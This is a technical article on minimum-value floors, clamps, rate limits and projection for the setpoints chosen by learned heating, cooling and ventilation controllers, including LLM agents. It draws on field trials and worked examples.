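# Minimum-value floors on the setpoints of learned controllers

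## What is a setpoint floor?

A setpoint floor is a minimum on the target values that an automatic controller may send to equipment. In a heated house, the target is the temperature set on the thermostat, and a floor of 17 °C means the heating never receives a lower target, whatever software chose it. Engineers can also put floors on the targets for airflow in a ventilation system, water flow through a cooling plant, or the distance a car keeps from the one ahead. Floors don't require machine learning, but they matter more when a model trained on data chooses the targets, because nobody can list in advance every value such a model will produce.

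### Targets and the equipment that follows them

A setpoint is a target value that a lower-level controller works to reach. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chiller, the refrigeration machine that cools water for a large building. Each chiller has a setpoint for the temperature of its chilled water, and its own controls run the machine to reach that temperature.

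A house works the same way on a smaller scale. The thermostat is set to 20 °C, the sensor reads 18 °C, and the boiler runs until the sensor reads 20 °C. Larger equipment mostly uses a finer method, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adjusts a valve or a fan according to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. PID controllers are cheap and robust, and they remain the most common kind in industry, according to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of controllers for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC).

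In most houses, a person or a timer chooses the 20 °C setpoint. In a large building, a supervisory controller chooses the setpoints and leaves the equipment's own controls to reach them. Because rooms warm and cool slowly, the supervisory controller can take minutes over each choice while the equipment's controls keep correcting.

How slowly a room responds follows from the simplest heat model that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give, here with all sources of heat in one term:

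C × dT/dt = (T_out − T) / R + Q

T is the indoor temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature, R the resistance of the walls and windows to heat flow, C the heat the building stores per degree, and Q the heat coming in. One example is a house that loses 200 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outdoors and stores 8 kilowatt-hours per degree. When it is 0 °C outside, the house needs 4 kilowatts to stay at 20 °C and 2.4 kilowatts to stay at 12 °C. If the setpoint drops from 20 °C to 12 °C, the boiler switches off and the house cools, reaching 17 °C after about six and a half hours and 12 °C after about twenty. The setpoint and the temperature can therefore differ for most of a day, so a limit on one is not automatically a limit on the other.

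### Written rules and learned controllers

Most supervisory controllers follow rules that engineers wrote. In a chiller plant, these rules are called the sequence of operations, and they determine when each machine turns on or off and which setpoint it receives. A heating rule that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe as representative holds rooms at 69.8 °F (21 °C) from 7 am to 10 pm and at 60 °F (about 15.6 °C) overnight. Anyone who reads that rule can see that it will never set a target below 60 °F.

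Written rules are weak on efficiency because the best combination of setpoints changes with the weather, how much cooling or heating the building needs, and the condition of the machines. Luo and colleagues argue that it is very hard to write a sequence of operations that is close to the best in every condition, and they propose learning one from data.

A learned controller makes choices using a model or policy that engineers fitted to data or trained by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method, the controller receives a numerical reward for the results of its actions, and training shifts it toward actions that bring higher rewards. Luo and colleagues applied this method to cooling plants. Every five minutes, their controller took in about 50 sensor readings and put out 12 values, some for setpoints and some for on-off switches. The reward was the negative of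 the energy the plant used in those five minutes. They tested the controller on a university campus and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic, alternating it daily with the conventional controller for three months at each site. It used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

Another kind of learned controller fits a model that predicts energy use and temperatures from the setpoints, then searches for the setpoints with the best predicted outcome. The boundary between this and reinforcement learning is unclear. The system of Luo and colleagues retrains its networks every day on the plant's records and scores about 100,000 candidate actions at each step, which is also a search over a fitted model. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, counts this system as reinforcement learning but excludes Google's data-centre cooling,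 citing the lack of a public primary source showing that a reinforcement-learning controller ran it. Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, describe their core algorithm as similar to the data-centre one. The distinction hardly matters for a floor, because both kinds of controller output a number.

The newest kind is the language-model agent, in which a large language model reads sensor values as text and answers with setpoints. In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) tested one in a rented office in Yokohama during one winter. Every two hours, GPT-4 received temperatures, estimated power use and the comfort votes of the people at their desks, and proposed a temperature for each of seven HVAC units. The researchers ran each query ten times and used the most frequent answer. Average daily electricity use fell by up to 47.92% compared with the ordinary automatic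 mode, and reported comfort improved. But the ordinary mode held 23 °C all day, while the model sometimes chose 19 or 20 °C or switched units off, so any lower target would probably have produced some of the saving.

The researchers in the Yokohama trial set a lower limit of a sort by writing a permitted range, for example 18 to 26 °C, into the model's prompt, and human operators checked the settings. A range in a prompt influences what the model proposes but does not stop a proposal of 12 °C from reaching the equipment, so the trial relied on the operators for that. In their review, *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) also conclude that prompts alone cannot enforce limits on comfort, setpoints or equipment capacity.

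In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints on a working test plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies very dry air of the kind industrial dry rooms need. Every command went through one piece of ordinary software, which checked it against a permitted range before writing it to the plant. The agents brought the controlled quantity into its target band in 12 of 14 live runs. This shows that such an agent can operate a plant, but 14 runs are far too few to show how often it would propose something dangerous.

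These trials are small. Neubauer and colleagues coded 66 studies of language models in HVAC published up to March 2026. Four were at pilot level, and none reported sustained operation. Of the 15 studies mainly about control, 12 ran only in simulation. Reinforcement learning has a longer record, but the review also finds few demonstrations of it in real buildings compared with the number of simulations.

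### The formula

A floor sits between the learned controller and the equipment. The value that the controller puts out is the proposed setpoint, and the value that the equipment receives is the applied setpoint. The floor connects them:

applied setpoint = max(floor, proposed setpoint)

A floor of 17 °C raises a proposed setpoint of 12 °C to 17 °C and leaves a proposed setpoint of 19 °C unchanged. A floor binds when it changes the command, as it does in the first case. A floor that never binds does not affect the controller's behaviour.

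A ceiling is the maximum setpoint allowed, so a ceiling of 23 °C changes a proposed 30 °C to 23 °C. A clamp replaces any value outside its limits with the nearest limit, and a floor is the lower half of a clamp. A rate limit restricts how far the setpoint may move in a given time, such as one degree per hour. Joo and Kim combined absolute limits with limits on the size of each step and on the total change per hour.

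Whether a setpoint needs a lower or an upper limit depends on the equipment. In heating, the danger is usually a setpoint that is too low. Server-room cooling needs a ceiling on the temperature setpoint, because the danger there is too much heat. For airflow, too low a setpoint is hazardous in both summer and winter.

The formula does not depend on the weather, the house or the reasoning that led to 12 °C. A programmer can check it in a minute, and it keeps working when the model behind it changes, which happened every day in the plants of Luo and colleagues. It does need a sensible number, and a lower limit is not necessarily there to protect people. *ThermoLLM* (2026) tests a language-model controller in a simulated five-zone office that allows heating setpoints from 12.0 to 23.25 °C, so the 12 °C proposal from the example would pass unchanged. Those bounds describe what the simulated building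 accepts, not what its occupants could tolerate.

A floor can be a constant or the output of a rule, such as one that gives a lower value at night than when people are in the building. When several setpoints must satisfy limits jointly, applying a floor to each one separately may not be enough. Engineers then use projection, which replaces the whole set of values with the nearest permitted set, or switch to a rule-based fallback controller.

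### Limits on the command and limits on the room

A setpoint floor is an action constraint, a limit on what the controller may command. For example, a 17 °C floor stops the controller from setting the thermostat target below 17 °C, but it does not guarantee that the living room stays at or above 17 °C. That guarantee would be a state constraint, a limit on what the physical system may do.

Luo and colleagues write the two kinds of constraint separately and call the second kind observation constraints. Action constraints have the form x ≤ a ≤ y, where a is the command and x and y are its lower and upper limits. Observation constraints have the form c(s) ≤ u, where s is a sequence of future sensor readings, c computes a quantity from them, such as the highest temperature over a certain period, and u is the limit. Their controller had to satisfy 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints.

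The software can check an action constraint against numbers it already holds and discard every offending command before sending anything, but to check an observation constraint it has to predict how the plant will respond. The controller of Luo and colleagues makes that prediction with a group of neural networks. It keeps a candidate action only if μ + ασ ≤ u, where μ is the networks' average forecast, σ is the spread between their forecasts, and α sets how much weight the spread gets. The margin makes the test cautious, but the test still depends on the forecast. Rawat writes in his account of the system that the observation constraints hold if the prediction model is right. In the live tests the plant stayed within them most of the time, at a rate comparable to the conventional controller's. Some of the violations, by both controllers, occurred because the engineers had set the limits too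 tight.

The example house shows how the two kinds differ. Suppose its boiler can deliver at most 6 kilowatts. The house loses 200 watts for each degree it is warmer than outdoors, so the boiler can keep it at most 30 degrees above the outdoor temperature. On a night of −15 °C, the living room settles at 15 °C, even though the floor works as designed and the setpoint stays at 17 °C.

### When a low value is dangerous

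A setting is safety-critical when a wrong value can injure people or wreck equipment before anyone corrects it. Neubauer and colleagues similarly classify comfort setpoints as low-risk, and equipment sequencing, emergency ventilation and emergency boiler shutdown as high-risk. None of the 66 studies let a language model issue high-risk commands without human oversight.

However, sorting commands by type doesn't account for their values. A heating setpoint of 19 °C in an office full of healthy adults is a matter of comfort. A setpoint of 8 °C in the flat of a frail eighty-year-old can lead to hypothermia, and one close to 0 °C in an empty house during a hard frost may let the pipes in the outer walls freeze and burst. A heating setpoint is low-risk only while it stays within a reasonable range, and a floor is an easy way to keep it there.

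Ventilation leaves less time to correct a low setpoint, because bad air can build up faster than a house cools. If the airflow setpoint is too low, carbon monoxide accumulates in an underground car park, and solvent vapour may accumulate in a laboratory. Low airflow can also affect the equipment. The plant that Joo and Kim studied had a cascade of stops at low airflow, one of four real incidents that they turned into diagnosis tests for their agents.

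In a car with adaptive cruise control, the setpoint is the gap to the vehicle in front, usually measured in seconds. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a gap of half a second is 15 metres. If the system needs half a second to detect that the car ahead is braking and apply its own brakes, it has used up the whole margin before it begins to slow down.

In heating and ventilation, lower setpoints use less energy, because a cooler room needs less fuel and a slower fan needs less electricity. A reward for saving energy therefore pushes a learned controller toward low setpoints, which are also the harmful ones.

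## Why do learned controllers choose extreme setpoints?

A controller that minimises a cost function will choose a setpoint of 10 °C whenever that value has the lowest cost, however absurd it is. Extreme setpoints therefore usually come from a cost function that doesn't match what people want, or from a model that predicts the setpoint's effects incorrectly. Faulty sensors and deliberate experiments during training can also cause them.

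### A badly weighted objective

Many learned controllers in buildings weigh energy against comfort in a single sum. A simple version for a heated room whose occupants prefer 20 °C is

cost = e × s + w × (s − 20)²

Here s is the setpoint in °C, e the energy cost per degree and w the weight on comfort. The cost is lowest where a small change in the setpoint no longer alters it, which means e + 2w(s − 20) = 0. Solving for s gives

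s = 20 − e / (2w)

With e = 1 and the same house, weather and occupants, a weight of 0.25 puts the best setpoint at 18 °C and a weight of 0.05 puts it at 10 °C. Mistakes in the weight also shift the setpoint more when the weight is small. Cutting the weight by a fifth lowers the setpoint from 18 °C to 17.5 °C in the first case and from 10 °C to 7.5 °C in the second.

The squared term eventually stops the setpoint from falling. Suppose instead that discomfort adds w to the cost for every degree below 20 °C, so that cost = e × s + w × (20 − s). Each degree of cooling now changes the cost by the same amount. If e is larger than w, the lowest setpoint the controller may choose minimizes the cost, and if w is larger, the highest does. A purely linear cost always has an optimum at a limit. Designers can remove the upper extreme by penalizing only temperatures below the target, but then the best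 setpoint is either the target or the bottom of the range.

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a linear penalty of this kind in a detailed simulation of a Brussels house with a heat pump. Their controllers set the heat pump's compressor directly instead of sending a room setpoint. They tried twelve comfort weights between 0.02 and 2, and at the low end the best-scoring plan was not to heat at all. Over a two-week test, the house then accumulated 2,390 kelvin-hours of discomfort, an average of about 7 °C outside the comfort band. At a weight of 2, it accumulated between 6 and 15 kelvin-hours.

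The same thing happened to the reinforcement-learning controllers and to one that used model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead with a model of the building and replans at every step. So the problem is in choosing w and isn't specific to learning. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial.

Liebeskind and colleagues also tried replacing the weight with a strict comfort requirement. The house sometimes started outside the comfort band and had no cooling, so no controller could meet the requirement at every step, and in practice it acted as a very large weight. The strict versions used about 7% more energy under MPC and about 30% more under reinforcement learning than the weighted versions at w = 2. All of them still left the comfort band at times.

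If the cost ignores comfort, the best setpoints are the lowest ones allowed. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) measures the resulting cost in the building simulator sbsim by holding both setpoints at their minimum, about 12 °C for the supply air and 37 °C for the supply water. The "floor" in its title is the lowest achievable cost, which is above zero because fans and pumps keep running. Extending the range downward lowers the best setpoint too. When the experimenters lowered the water limit to about 17 °C, the setpoint failed the simulator's physics check because the outdoor air was sometimes warmer than the water setpoint.

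### Actions the data did not cover

A sensible weight does not help if the forecasts are wrong. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term "extrapolation error" for a fault in controllers that learn from a fixed set of records: the model assigns unrealistic values to actions that the records do not contain. Some of those values are too high and some too low, but a controller that searches for the best forecast will tend to pick actions whose values are too high.

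Suppose ten candidate setpoints would each actually cost 100 units. Five lie within the range of past records, and the model's forecast for each is off by 10 units. The other five lie outside that range, and their forecasts are off by 30. Each error is independent and equally likely to be up or down. The controller chooses the setpoint with the lowest forecast. At least one of the outside forecasts will be 70 unless all five err upward, which has a 1 in 32 chance. The controller therefore picks an untried setpoint about 97% of the time, although no setpoint saves anything. Errors at neighbouring setpoints are usually correlated, so a real controller would pick untried setpoints less often than this, but it would still be biased towards them.

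*Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states the general result. Let Q(a) be the true value of an action a and Q̂(a) the model's estimate of it. Even if the errors average out to zero for every single action,

average of [max Q̂(a)] ≥ max Q(a)

The gap is worse where the estimates are noisier, and they are noisiest where data are scarce.

Fujimoto and colleagues used a simulated hopping robot to show how overrating actions can harm learning. In one test, two learners trained on identical data, but only one chose the actions that generated the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, the learner received a million steps recorded from a trained expert. It soon moved away from the expert's actions toward ones it overrated, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

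If a controller can try the overrated action, the bad result corrects the estimate in the next round of training. A controller trained on fixed records never gets that correction. Further training can even increase the error. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out that neural networks are smooth, so raising the value of one action may also raise an overestimate nearby. Engineers cannot repair the records by giving some entries more weight because, as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) notes, no reweighting can supply an action missing from them.

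Building records often cover only a narrow range of setpoints. If a house has only ever had setpoints between 18 and 22 °C, the model can learn that each degree lower saves energy, and it may extend that trend to 12 °C. The records contain no data on what happens to the occupants or the pipes at 12 °C. Extrapolation error alone doesn't favour low setpoints over high ones, but an objective that rewards saving energy does.

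### Models that ignored the setpoints

Narrow records can also produce a model whose predictions don't depend on the setpoint. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from their cooling plants' rule-based controller, and many of its actions never changed because its rules were fixed. When they varied the actions fed into their early models, the forecasts often stayed the same because the models were predicting energy use from the state of the plant alone.

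Ordinary accuracy checks did not reveal this fault. The models' error on the old records was low because ignoring an input that stayed constant in those records does not make a model less accurate on them. The team found the fault by testing how forecasts responded to single changes whose effects engineers understood. For example, running two chillers uses more energy than running one at a low cooling load, but less at a high load. The early models' forecasts did not change when the number of chillers changed.

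With such a model, a controller that compares forecasts scores 12 °C and 20 °C about the same. Small accidental differences then determine the choice, which can fall anywhere in the permitted range. Luo and colleagues describe the insensitivity but not a run of extreme setpoints, so this last step is inferred from how the search works.

The team fixed much of the problem by cutting the model's inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and choosing the relevant actions for each forecast. Some relationships were still missing from the model, including the effect of the number of condenser water pumps on energy use. The team then trained only on data from days when the learned controller was running, although they had roughly ten times as much from the rule-based controller. The smaller dataset was more varied, which let the model separate the effect of an action from the conditions in which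 the rule-based controller had always taken it.

### Faulty sensors

Even an accurate model produces bad outputs when its sensor readings are wrong. At the same plants, Luo and colleagues found missing data, sudden jumps, sensors stuck on one value and physically implausible readings. Some sensors used different units from the limits engineers had written for them.

A stuck sensor is especially misleading for a controller that saves energy. Suppose a heating controller measures comfort with a room sensor that is stuck at 20 °C. When it lowers the thermostat's setpoint, energy use falls and the sensor still reads 20 °C, so it lowers the setpoint again. The comfort weight cannot stop it, because the recorded discomfort is always zero.

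Gradual drift causes subtler errors. In one of the cooling plants, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe. The learned controller had learned from data that a chiller setpoint of 47 °F produced 45 °F water in the pipe, the highest temperature allowed there. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would deliver water 2 °F too warm until the model adjusted.

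### Exploration

Some extreme setpoints are deliberate. A controller learns the effect of an action by taking it, and exploration means choosing actions for the information they provide instead of their expected result. Luo and colleagues had their system explore on 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day at one decision every five minutes. The system normally penalized actions with uncertain forecasts to guard against extrapolation error, but when exploring it gave them a bonus if they had already passed the plant's constraints.

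Other methods explore at random. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one from data-centre cooling, in which each control variable takes random steps of limited size within a safe range. The step limit protects the equipment from sudden swings, but the variable can still drift as far as the range allows. If a heating setpoint starts at 20 °C and moves half a degree up or down each hour with equal probability, it will typically be about 4 °C away after 64 hours.

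Forbidding exploration also has a drawback, because it leaves the model with the narrow records that caused the problem. Simulators can help, because a controller can try 5 °C there without harming anyone, but it also learns the simulator's errors.

### A month in an Indiana house

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis et al., 2025) describes a field trial in which several of these causes occurred together. The trial took place in an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana. The 1920s house has 208 m² of floor area and a heat pump with electric backup heating. The researchers tested one MPC controller and one reinforcement-learning controller for about a month each. Both planned 24 hours ahead and sent the thermostat a new setpoint every hour. The occupants had asked for 18 °C from midnight to 6 am and 20 °C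 the rest of the day.

The two controllers used the same simple type of thermal model. Engineers fitted the MPC controller's model in advance and left it fixed. The reinforcement-learning controller began by imitating records of the ordinary thermostat, and after the first day it updated its model and cost weights every midnight. The MPC trial ran in February and March 2023, alternating with ordinary operation. The reinforcement-learning trial ran from 23 January to 23 February 2025, so the researchers had to adjust the energy figures for the weather.

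| | Ordinary thermostat | MPC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Mean indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Energy saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature (95% interval) | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3%) |
| Energy saving, adjusted for the indoor–outdoor difference (95% interval) | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2%) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9%) |
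| Predicted share of people dissatisfied with the temperature | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The difference in savings between the two controllers was not statistically significant. The second adjustment, which gives no credit for keeping the house colder, cuts the reinforcement-learning controller's saving from about 21% to 8%. This suggests that more than half of the saving came from lower indoor temperatures. The controller held the house 1.2 °C below the occupants' preferred average of 19.5 °C.

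The house was coldest at the start, when the controller's weight on temperature, w, was close to zero after the imitation stage. In the formula above, the best setpoint falls without limit as w approaches zero. Mulayim and colleagues report that the controller kept the house quite cold on the first day, when it was updating every two hours, and that the weight rose to about one by the end of that day. An occupant reported discomfort on the second day.

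The model's training records contained mostly constant setpoints, and the researchers chose not to explore during the trial, so the controller had little varied data to learn from. The model's parameter for heat from the sun drifted below zero, so sunshine cooled the house in the model. Despite these faults, the controller saved energy, and its setpoints were mostly reasonable.

The software also imposed a 17 °C floor on both controllers' setpoints. Occupants sent two more discomfort reports during the reinforcement-learning trial, on 13 and 15 February. Each time, the setpoint and the measured indoor temperature were both 18 °C, which matched the occupants' stated preference for that hour and was a degree above the floor, so the floor could not have prevented either report. Mulayim and colleagues give no indoor temperature for the report on the second day, so it is unclear whether the floor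 was binding then.

### Other recent tests

*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) studies the cooling plant at an Australian university. The learned controller broke the lower limit on the chillers' part-load ratio (the share of capacity at which a chiller runs) more often than the rules it was meant to improve on. The violations were short and happened when the campus needed less than 300 kilowatts of cooling. The learned controller's average ratio was slightly higher than the rules', 0.83 against 0.81, so checking only averages would have missed the violations.

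By contrast, a learned controller in an occupied house in Madrid stayed well away from extremes. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained it in a simulation of the house, then ran it in the real house from 24 March to 5 April 2026 without further training. It kept the underfloor heating water near 34 °C. The only departures from the comfort range they report were brief peaks in one zone, less than 1 °C too warm, which they attribute mainly to sunshine.

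Their reward may be part of the reason. It divides the energy term by √(1 + C), where C is the average number of degrees by which the rooms miss their comfort range. When the rooms are 3 °C out, energy counts half as much, so the incentive to save it weakens as the house gets colder. The researchers also trained the model on varied weather and occupant-chosen temperatures. But the live test covered less than two weeks of a mild spring. In the coldest months of a simulated winter, the same controller let one bedroom fall up to 2 °C below its lower limit.

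## How is a floor built into the control system?

The floor itself takes one line of code. It works only if it receives a valid number and its output reaches the equipment, so engineers build checks around it.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually complete series of checks for a hotel's cooling system. The learned controller proposes positions for chilled-water valves, from 0 to 100% open, instead of temperature setpoints, but the same checks would suit either. Since 19 September 2026 it has run in shadow mode on 104 units, meaning the software logs its proposals while the hotel's conventional controller still operates the valves.

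### The path of one command

In the example house, the floor is 17 °C, the ceiling is 23 °C and the thermostat is now set to 20 °C. The learned controller's proposed setpoint is 12 °C.

Before comparing that value with the floor, the software has to check that it is a number. A model whose arithmetic breaks down can output "not a number" (NaN), which is neither larger nor smaller than anything else. In Python, max(17, NaN) gives 17 but max(NaN, 17) gives NaN, so whether the floor stops a NaN depends on the order of the two inputs. A number in the wrong unit is harder to spot. If a model trained on Fahrenheit data proposes 68 for a Celsius thermostat, the value passes the floor and only the ceiling blocks it.

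A valid setpoint can also be out of date. If the connection to the learned controller drops, the thermostat keeps its last setpoint, which may no longer suit the weather. A timestamp on each proposal lets the receiving software reject old ones, and a timer can trigger the fallback controller when no new proposal arrives. The readings behind each proposal also need to be recent. In the cooling plants that Luo and colleagues describe, the controller had to decide within a minute of receiving fresh readings. If a sensor's data had a short gap, the software used an earlier value from within a set period.

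Ali and colleagues clip incoming temperatures to a physically plausible range before their forecasting model uses them. They fill gaps in the readings with a running average of the same unit's readings at that time of day, weighted toward the last three days. They acknowledge that a wrong reading inside the plausible range still gets through.

Next come the clamp and the rate limit. Ali and colleagues combine them in one formula:

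applied = clip(previous + clip(proposed − previous, −10, 10), 0, 100)

Here clip(x, low, high) replaces x with the nearest value between low and high. The inner clip limits the valve's movement to ten percentage points per five-minute cycle, and the outer clip keeps the result between 0 and 100%. If the example house had a rate limit of one degree an hour and the controller kept proposing 12 °C, the thermostat's setpoint would drop to 19 °C, then 18 °C, then 17 °C, and stay there.

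The order of clamping and rate limiting matters when the floor changes. Suppose the floor rises from 15 °C at night to 17 °C at 7 am, and the setpoint is at 15 °C. If the software clamps first and then limits the change to 1 °C, the thermostat receives 16 °C at 7 am, which is below the floor. If it clamps last, the thermostat receives 17 °C, but the setpoint jumps by two degrees. Ali and colleagues clamp last, so their system always keeps the setpoint within the range, even when that requires a jump.

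"Previous" in the formula means the last command the equipment carried out, whoever issued it. Suppose an operator has opened a valve to 80%, and the learned controller, whose last output was 30%, now outputs 20%. If the formula measures the change from the operator's command, the valve moves to 70%, then 60%, and reaches 20% after half an hour. If it measures from the controller's last output, the change counts as a permitted ten-point step, and the valve closes by 60 points at once.

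Ali and colleagues also make the valve hold its position for three cycles and ignore changes smaller than 2%, which reduces wear. They report that the rate limit barely engaged in the shadow trial. This is weak evidence of how often it would engage in live use, because the software measured each step from commands that the conventional controller was still issuing.

After these checks, the software sends the value. Ali and colleagues allow only one program to write to the hotel's control system, and only for units registered as live, so the learned controller can't move a valve by itself. But the clamp and the rate limit run in the same service as the learned controller, so a bug there could still pass an unclamped value to the program that writes.

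Equipment does not always apply the setpoint it is sent. BACnet, a common communication standard for building equipment, lets several sources command the same setpoint, each at one of 16 priority levels, and the equipment follows the highest one in use. A command can therefore arrive correctly but have no effect if an operator's override ranks above it. In the plants of Luo and colleagues, the building management system (BMS), the central software that runs the building's equipment, could also modify a command before passing it on. The sender has to read the setpoint back to find out which value is in effect.

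A status message is a poor substitute for reading the value. In testing, Ali and colleagues found that 78 of 104 units showed a status of active control while the interface was sending them no command.

The log should hold both the proposed and the applied setpoint. A record of 17 °C alone doesn't show whether the controller proposed 17 °C, 12 °C or −40 °C, or how often the floor raises the proposed value. Retraining on the log also requires both values, to identify which command produced the result. In the hotel system, every abnormal event goes into an error file. An empty file should mean a day without errors, but it can also mean that the logger crashed, so a regular entry confirming that the logger is still running is useful.

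When a check fails, the software needs a default. For a short gap in the data, it can usually keep the last applied setpoint. Clamping to the floor suits proposals that are plausible but too low. A proposal of −40 °C suggests a broken model or sensor. Clamping would raise it to an acceptable 17 °C, but it is safer to reject the proposal and start the fallback controller.

Ali and colleagues keep a chain of written rules as their fallback and automate the decision about when the learned controller takes over from them. A unit can move from shadow to active control after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 0.40, or when an operator approves it. It returns to shadow when its measured violation rate reaches 0.60. The gap between the two thresholds stops a unit from switching back and forth, but 0.60 is a lenient limit that would catch a controller that fails persistently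 without preventing a single dangerous command.

### Where to put the limits

Engineers can enforce a minimum in the learned controller, in the site's control system, in the device's firmware (its built-in software), or in a hardwired interlock, an electrical circuit that starts or stops equipment without software.

| Place | Example | Works if the learned controller's software fails? | Main weakness |
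|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | The search never considers setpoints below 17 °C | No | A bad software update can remove the limit |
| Site's control system | The BMS raises 12 °C to 17 °C | Yes | It protects only against commands that pass through it |
| Device firmware | The thermostat refuses targets below 5 °C | Yes | The maker chose the limit without knowing the building or its occupants |
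| Hardwired interlock | A frost thermostat starts the boiler when a pipe gets close to freezing | Yes | It has one coarse threshold, and changing it requires a technician |

Building the limit into the learned controller gives the best choices, because the controller can then pick the fan speed and water temperature that work best at the 17 °C minimum. If the BMS instead raises a 12 °C setpoint to 17 °C afterwards, the fan speed is still the one chosen for 12 °C. However, a limit applied after the controller is more dependable, because it stays in place when engineers replace or retrain the model.

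Many designs use both limits. The second adds little protection if the two can fail for the same reason, for example if both programs read the floor from the same file and someone types 7 instead of 17.

Some designers penalize bad actions in the reward instead of imposing a limit. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a controller that corrected actions after the policy chose them. It had far fewer temperature violations than one trained with penalties and still saved substantial power. It had also first been trained to imitate existing control data, so the correction step may not be the only reason for these results.

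An interlock can't enforce a setpoint floor, because a setpoint is only a number in software and an interlock responds to the physical quantity. On a chiller, for example, a flow switch can stop the compressor when water stops moving through the machine, whatever the setpoints are. This makes interlocks useful against faults that a floor can't detect, such as a pump that fails while the flow setpoint is reasonable.

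### When setpoints depend on each other

Clamping setpoints separately can produce a forbidden combination even when each is within its own range. *Exploring Deep Reinforcement Learning for Holistic Smart Building Control* (Ding, Cerpa and Du, 2023) describes a university building whose rules require each zone's heating setpoint to be between 65 and 72 °F and its cooling setpoint between 72 and 80 °F. The heating setpoint must also be at least 1 °F below the cooling setpoint, which helps keep the two systems from working against each other.

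Suppose a learned controller proposes 75 °F for heating and 70 °F for cooling. The separate clamps change both to 72 °F. Both values are within range, but the gap between them is zero.

Projection looks for the permitted pair closest to the proposal. Let h be the heating setpoint and c the cooling setpoint. The problem is to

minimize (h − 75)² + (c − 70)²

subject to 65 ≤ h ≤ 72, 72 ≤ c ≤ 80 and h ≤ c − 1

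Because the proposal breaks the gap rule, the nearest permitted pair has a gap of exactly 1 °F, so c = h + 1. The squared distance from the proposal is then (h − 75)² + (h − 69)², which is smallest at h = 72. The nearest permitted setpoints are therefore 72 °F for heating and 73 °F for cooling.

Other repairs also satisfy the rules but give different answers:

| Method | Heating | Cooling | Gap | Squared distance from proposal |
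|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp each value separately | 72 °F | 72 °F | 0 °F (forbidden) | 13 |
| Project the proposal | 72 °F | 73 °F | 1 °F | 18 |
| Clamp separately, then project the result | 71.5 °F | 72.5 °F | 1 °F | 18.5 |
| Clamp cooling first, then cap heating at 1 °F below it | 71 °F | 72 °F | 1 °F | 20 |

Clamping the heating setpoint first and then giving the cooling setpoint a floor of h + 1 also produces 72 and 73 °F. This is easier to program than projection, but it gives priority to whichever setpoint the software handles first. Here, that order determines whether cooling starts at 72 or 73 °F.

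In general, if p is the list of proposed values and C is the set of all permitted combinations, projection finds the a in C that minimizes ‖a − p‖², the sum of the squared differences. When C only restricts each value to its own range, projection gives the same result as clamping each value separately. When the limits are linear, as they are here, there is exactly one nearest point, and standard software finds it quickly. If C is empty, projection has no solution and the fallback controller has to take over.

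Which setpoints are nearest depends on the units, because a difference of one degree and a difference of one litre per second count equally in the sum unless engineers scale them first. Projection also does not account for which correction is safer, so the scaling should give more weight to setpoints where a large change would do more harm.

The building's own rules keep the heating and cooling setpoints apart in another way. They start heating at 70 °F and cooling at 74 °F, and adjustments move both by the same amount unless one reaches its limit. The gap can't fall below 4 °F, because when one setpoint stops at a limit, the other is either at least 7 °F away or moving further away. A learned controller that chooses the two setpoints independently doesn't have this protection.

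On-off switches and whole-number settings make projection harder. In one of Luo and colleagues' plants, the controller could set one to three condenser-water pumps and a flow between 700 and 5,400 gallons per minute. One pump and 5,400 gallons per minute are each within range, but a single pump may not be able to deliver that flow. Because the number of pumps must also be whole, the software has to compare complete combinations of pump count and flow.

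### Limits that change with the room

A limit can also tighten as conditions get worse. *Computationally Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2022) describes such limits for a controller that sets a room's heating power directly. Inside the comfort band, the controller may choose any power. As the room gets too cold, the minimum power rises and forces the controller to heat. As the room gets too warm, the maximum power falls and forces it to stop.

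Di Natale and colleagues scale power from −1 (off) to 1 (full). Written as a share of full power, their limits for the heating season are

minimum = clip((L − m − T) / (n − m), 0, 1)²

maximum = 1 − clip((T − U − m) / (n − m), 0, 1)²

T is the room temperature, and L and U are the lower and upper ends of the comfort band. The limits begin to act when the room is m degrees outside the band, and at n degrees they leave the controller no choice. For a band of 20 to 23 °C with m = 0.5 and n = 1, they work out as follows:

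| Room temperature | Minimum power | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|
| 19 °C | 100% | 100% |
| 19.25 °C | 25% | 100% |
| 19.5 to 23.5 °C | 0% | 100% |
| 23.75 °C | 0% | 75% |
| 24 °C | 0% | 0% |

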